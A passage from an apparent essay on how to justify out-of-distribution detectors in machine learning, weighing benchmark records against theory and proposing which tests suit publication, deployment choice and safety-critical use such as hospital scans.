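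The opposing view is that a record of success covers only inputs like those already tested, so using a detector on other inputs requires a justification. This objection is especially strong for OOD detection, because a detector is meant to catch inputs the developer has not seen. For example, the factory's record doesn't show whether the detector will detect a cracked lens. On the ImageNet benchmarks, differences in training reversed the ranking of detectors even for networks with the same architecture, so a record may not hold after a seemingly minor change.

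But a justification has the same weakness, because its assumptions also have to hold for the new inputs. A proof that assumes OOD inputs lie far from the training data doesn't apply to a cracked lens that alters the image only slightly. The impossibility theorems don't excuse a detector's lack of justification. Lipton and Steinhardt note that researchers often cite the "no free lunch" theorem to defend heuristic methods without guarantees, although the theorem doesn't rule out methods that have them. The theorems on OOD detection likewise show that some assumption about the inputs is necessary, but they don't justify leaving it unstated.

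Anyone using a detector on untested inputs needs a reason to think they resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect the score. A good theory helps by identifying those ways. For example, the formula for the Mahalanobis score shows that shifting the features along a high-variance direction hardly changes the score. An engineer can therefore use a few images, instead of a new benchmark, to check whether a cracked lens shifts the features in such a direction. A theory can be useful in this way even if the features are not Gaussian, because the formula determines how the score responds to a shift regardless of their distribution.

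### Which test each decision needs

When a paper claims to explain why its detector works, the intervention test is the most important criterion for publication. A paper that attributes its detector's success to Gaussian features should show how detection changes when the features become more or less Gaussian. A paper that only reports benchmark results doesn't need such an experiment. Lipton and Steinhardt still allow speculation. They praise the paper on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, for confining its comparison with sexual reproduction to a section labelled as motivation.

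"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" criticizes theorems that make a paper seem more authoritative without supporting its main claim. For example, the paper that introduced Adam, a popular training algorithm, included a convergence theorem for convex problems, although it focused on non-convex ones, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. Adam's strong empirical results did not depend on the theorem. A paper on OOD detection should therefore state which of its empirical claims a theorem supports, if any.

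Choosing a detector for a particular application requires the strict form of the target test. The developer should list the OOD inputs that are likely to occur, explain why they are likely, and compare candidates on samples or simulations of them. The fit test can help find faults the developer can repair at this stage, such as large differences in feature norm. But it is a poor basis for choosing between networks, because the deviation score had almost no correlation with detection performance across the networks Müller and Hein measured.

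A detector relied on for safety has to pass the robustness test for false alarms and the adequacy test for missed scans. For false alarms, a hospital can use a conformal bound and work out how much drift it can tolerate. For missed scans, it needs either a direct test on a random sample from routine use or indirect tests with an argument that the differences from routine use don't matter. The detector doesn't need to pass the truth test. Van der Laan's astronauts need to know that the errors in the engineers' calculations are small enough, which is possible even when the assumptions are false. A hospital that can't find enough unfamiliar scans for a direct test can still use the detector as an additional alarm if it keeps the other checks that would catch a scan the detector missed.
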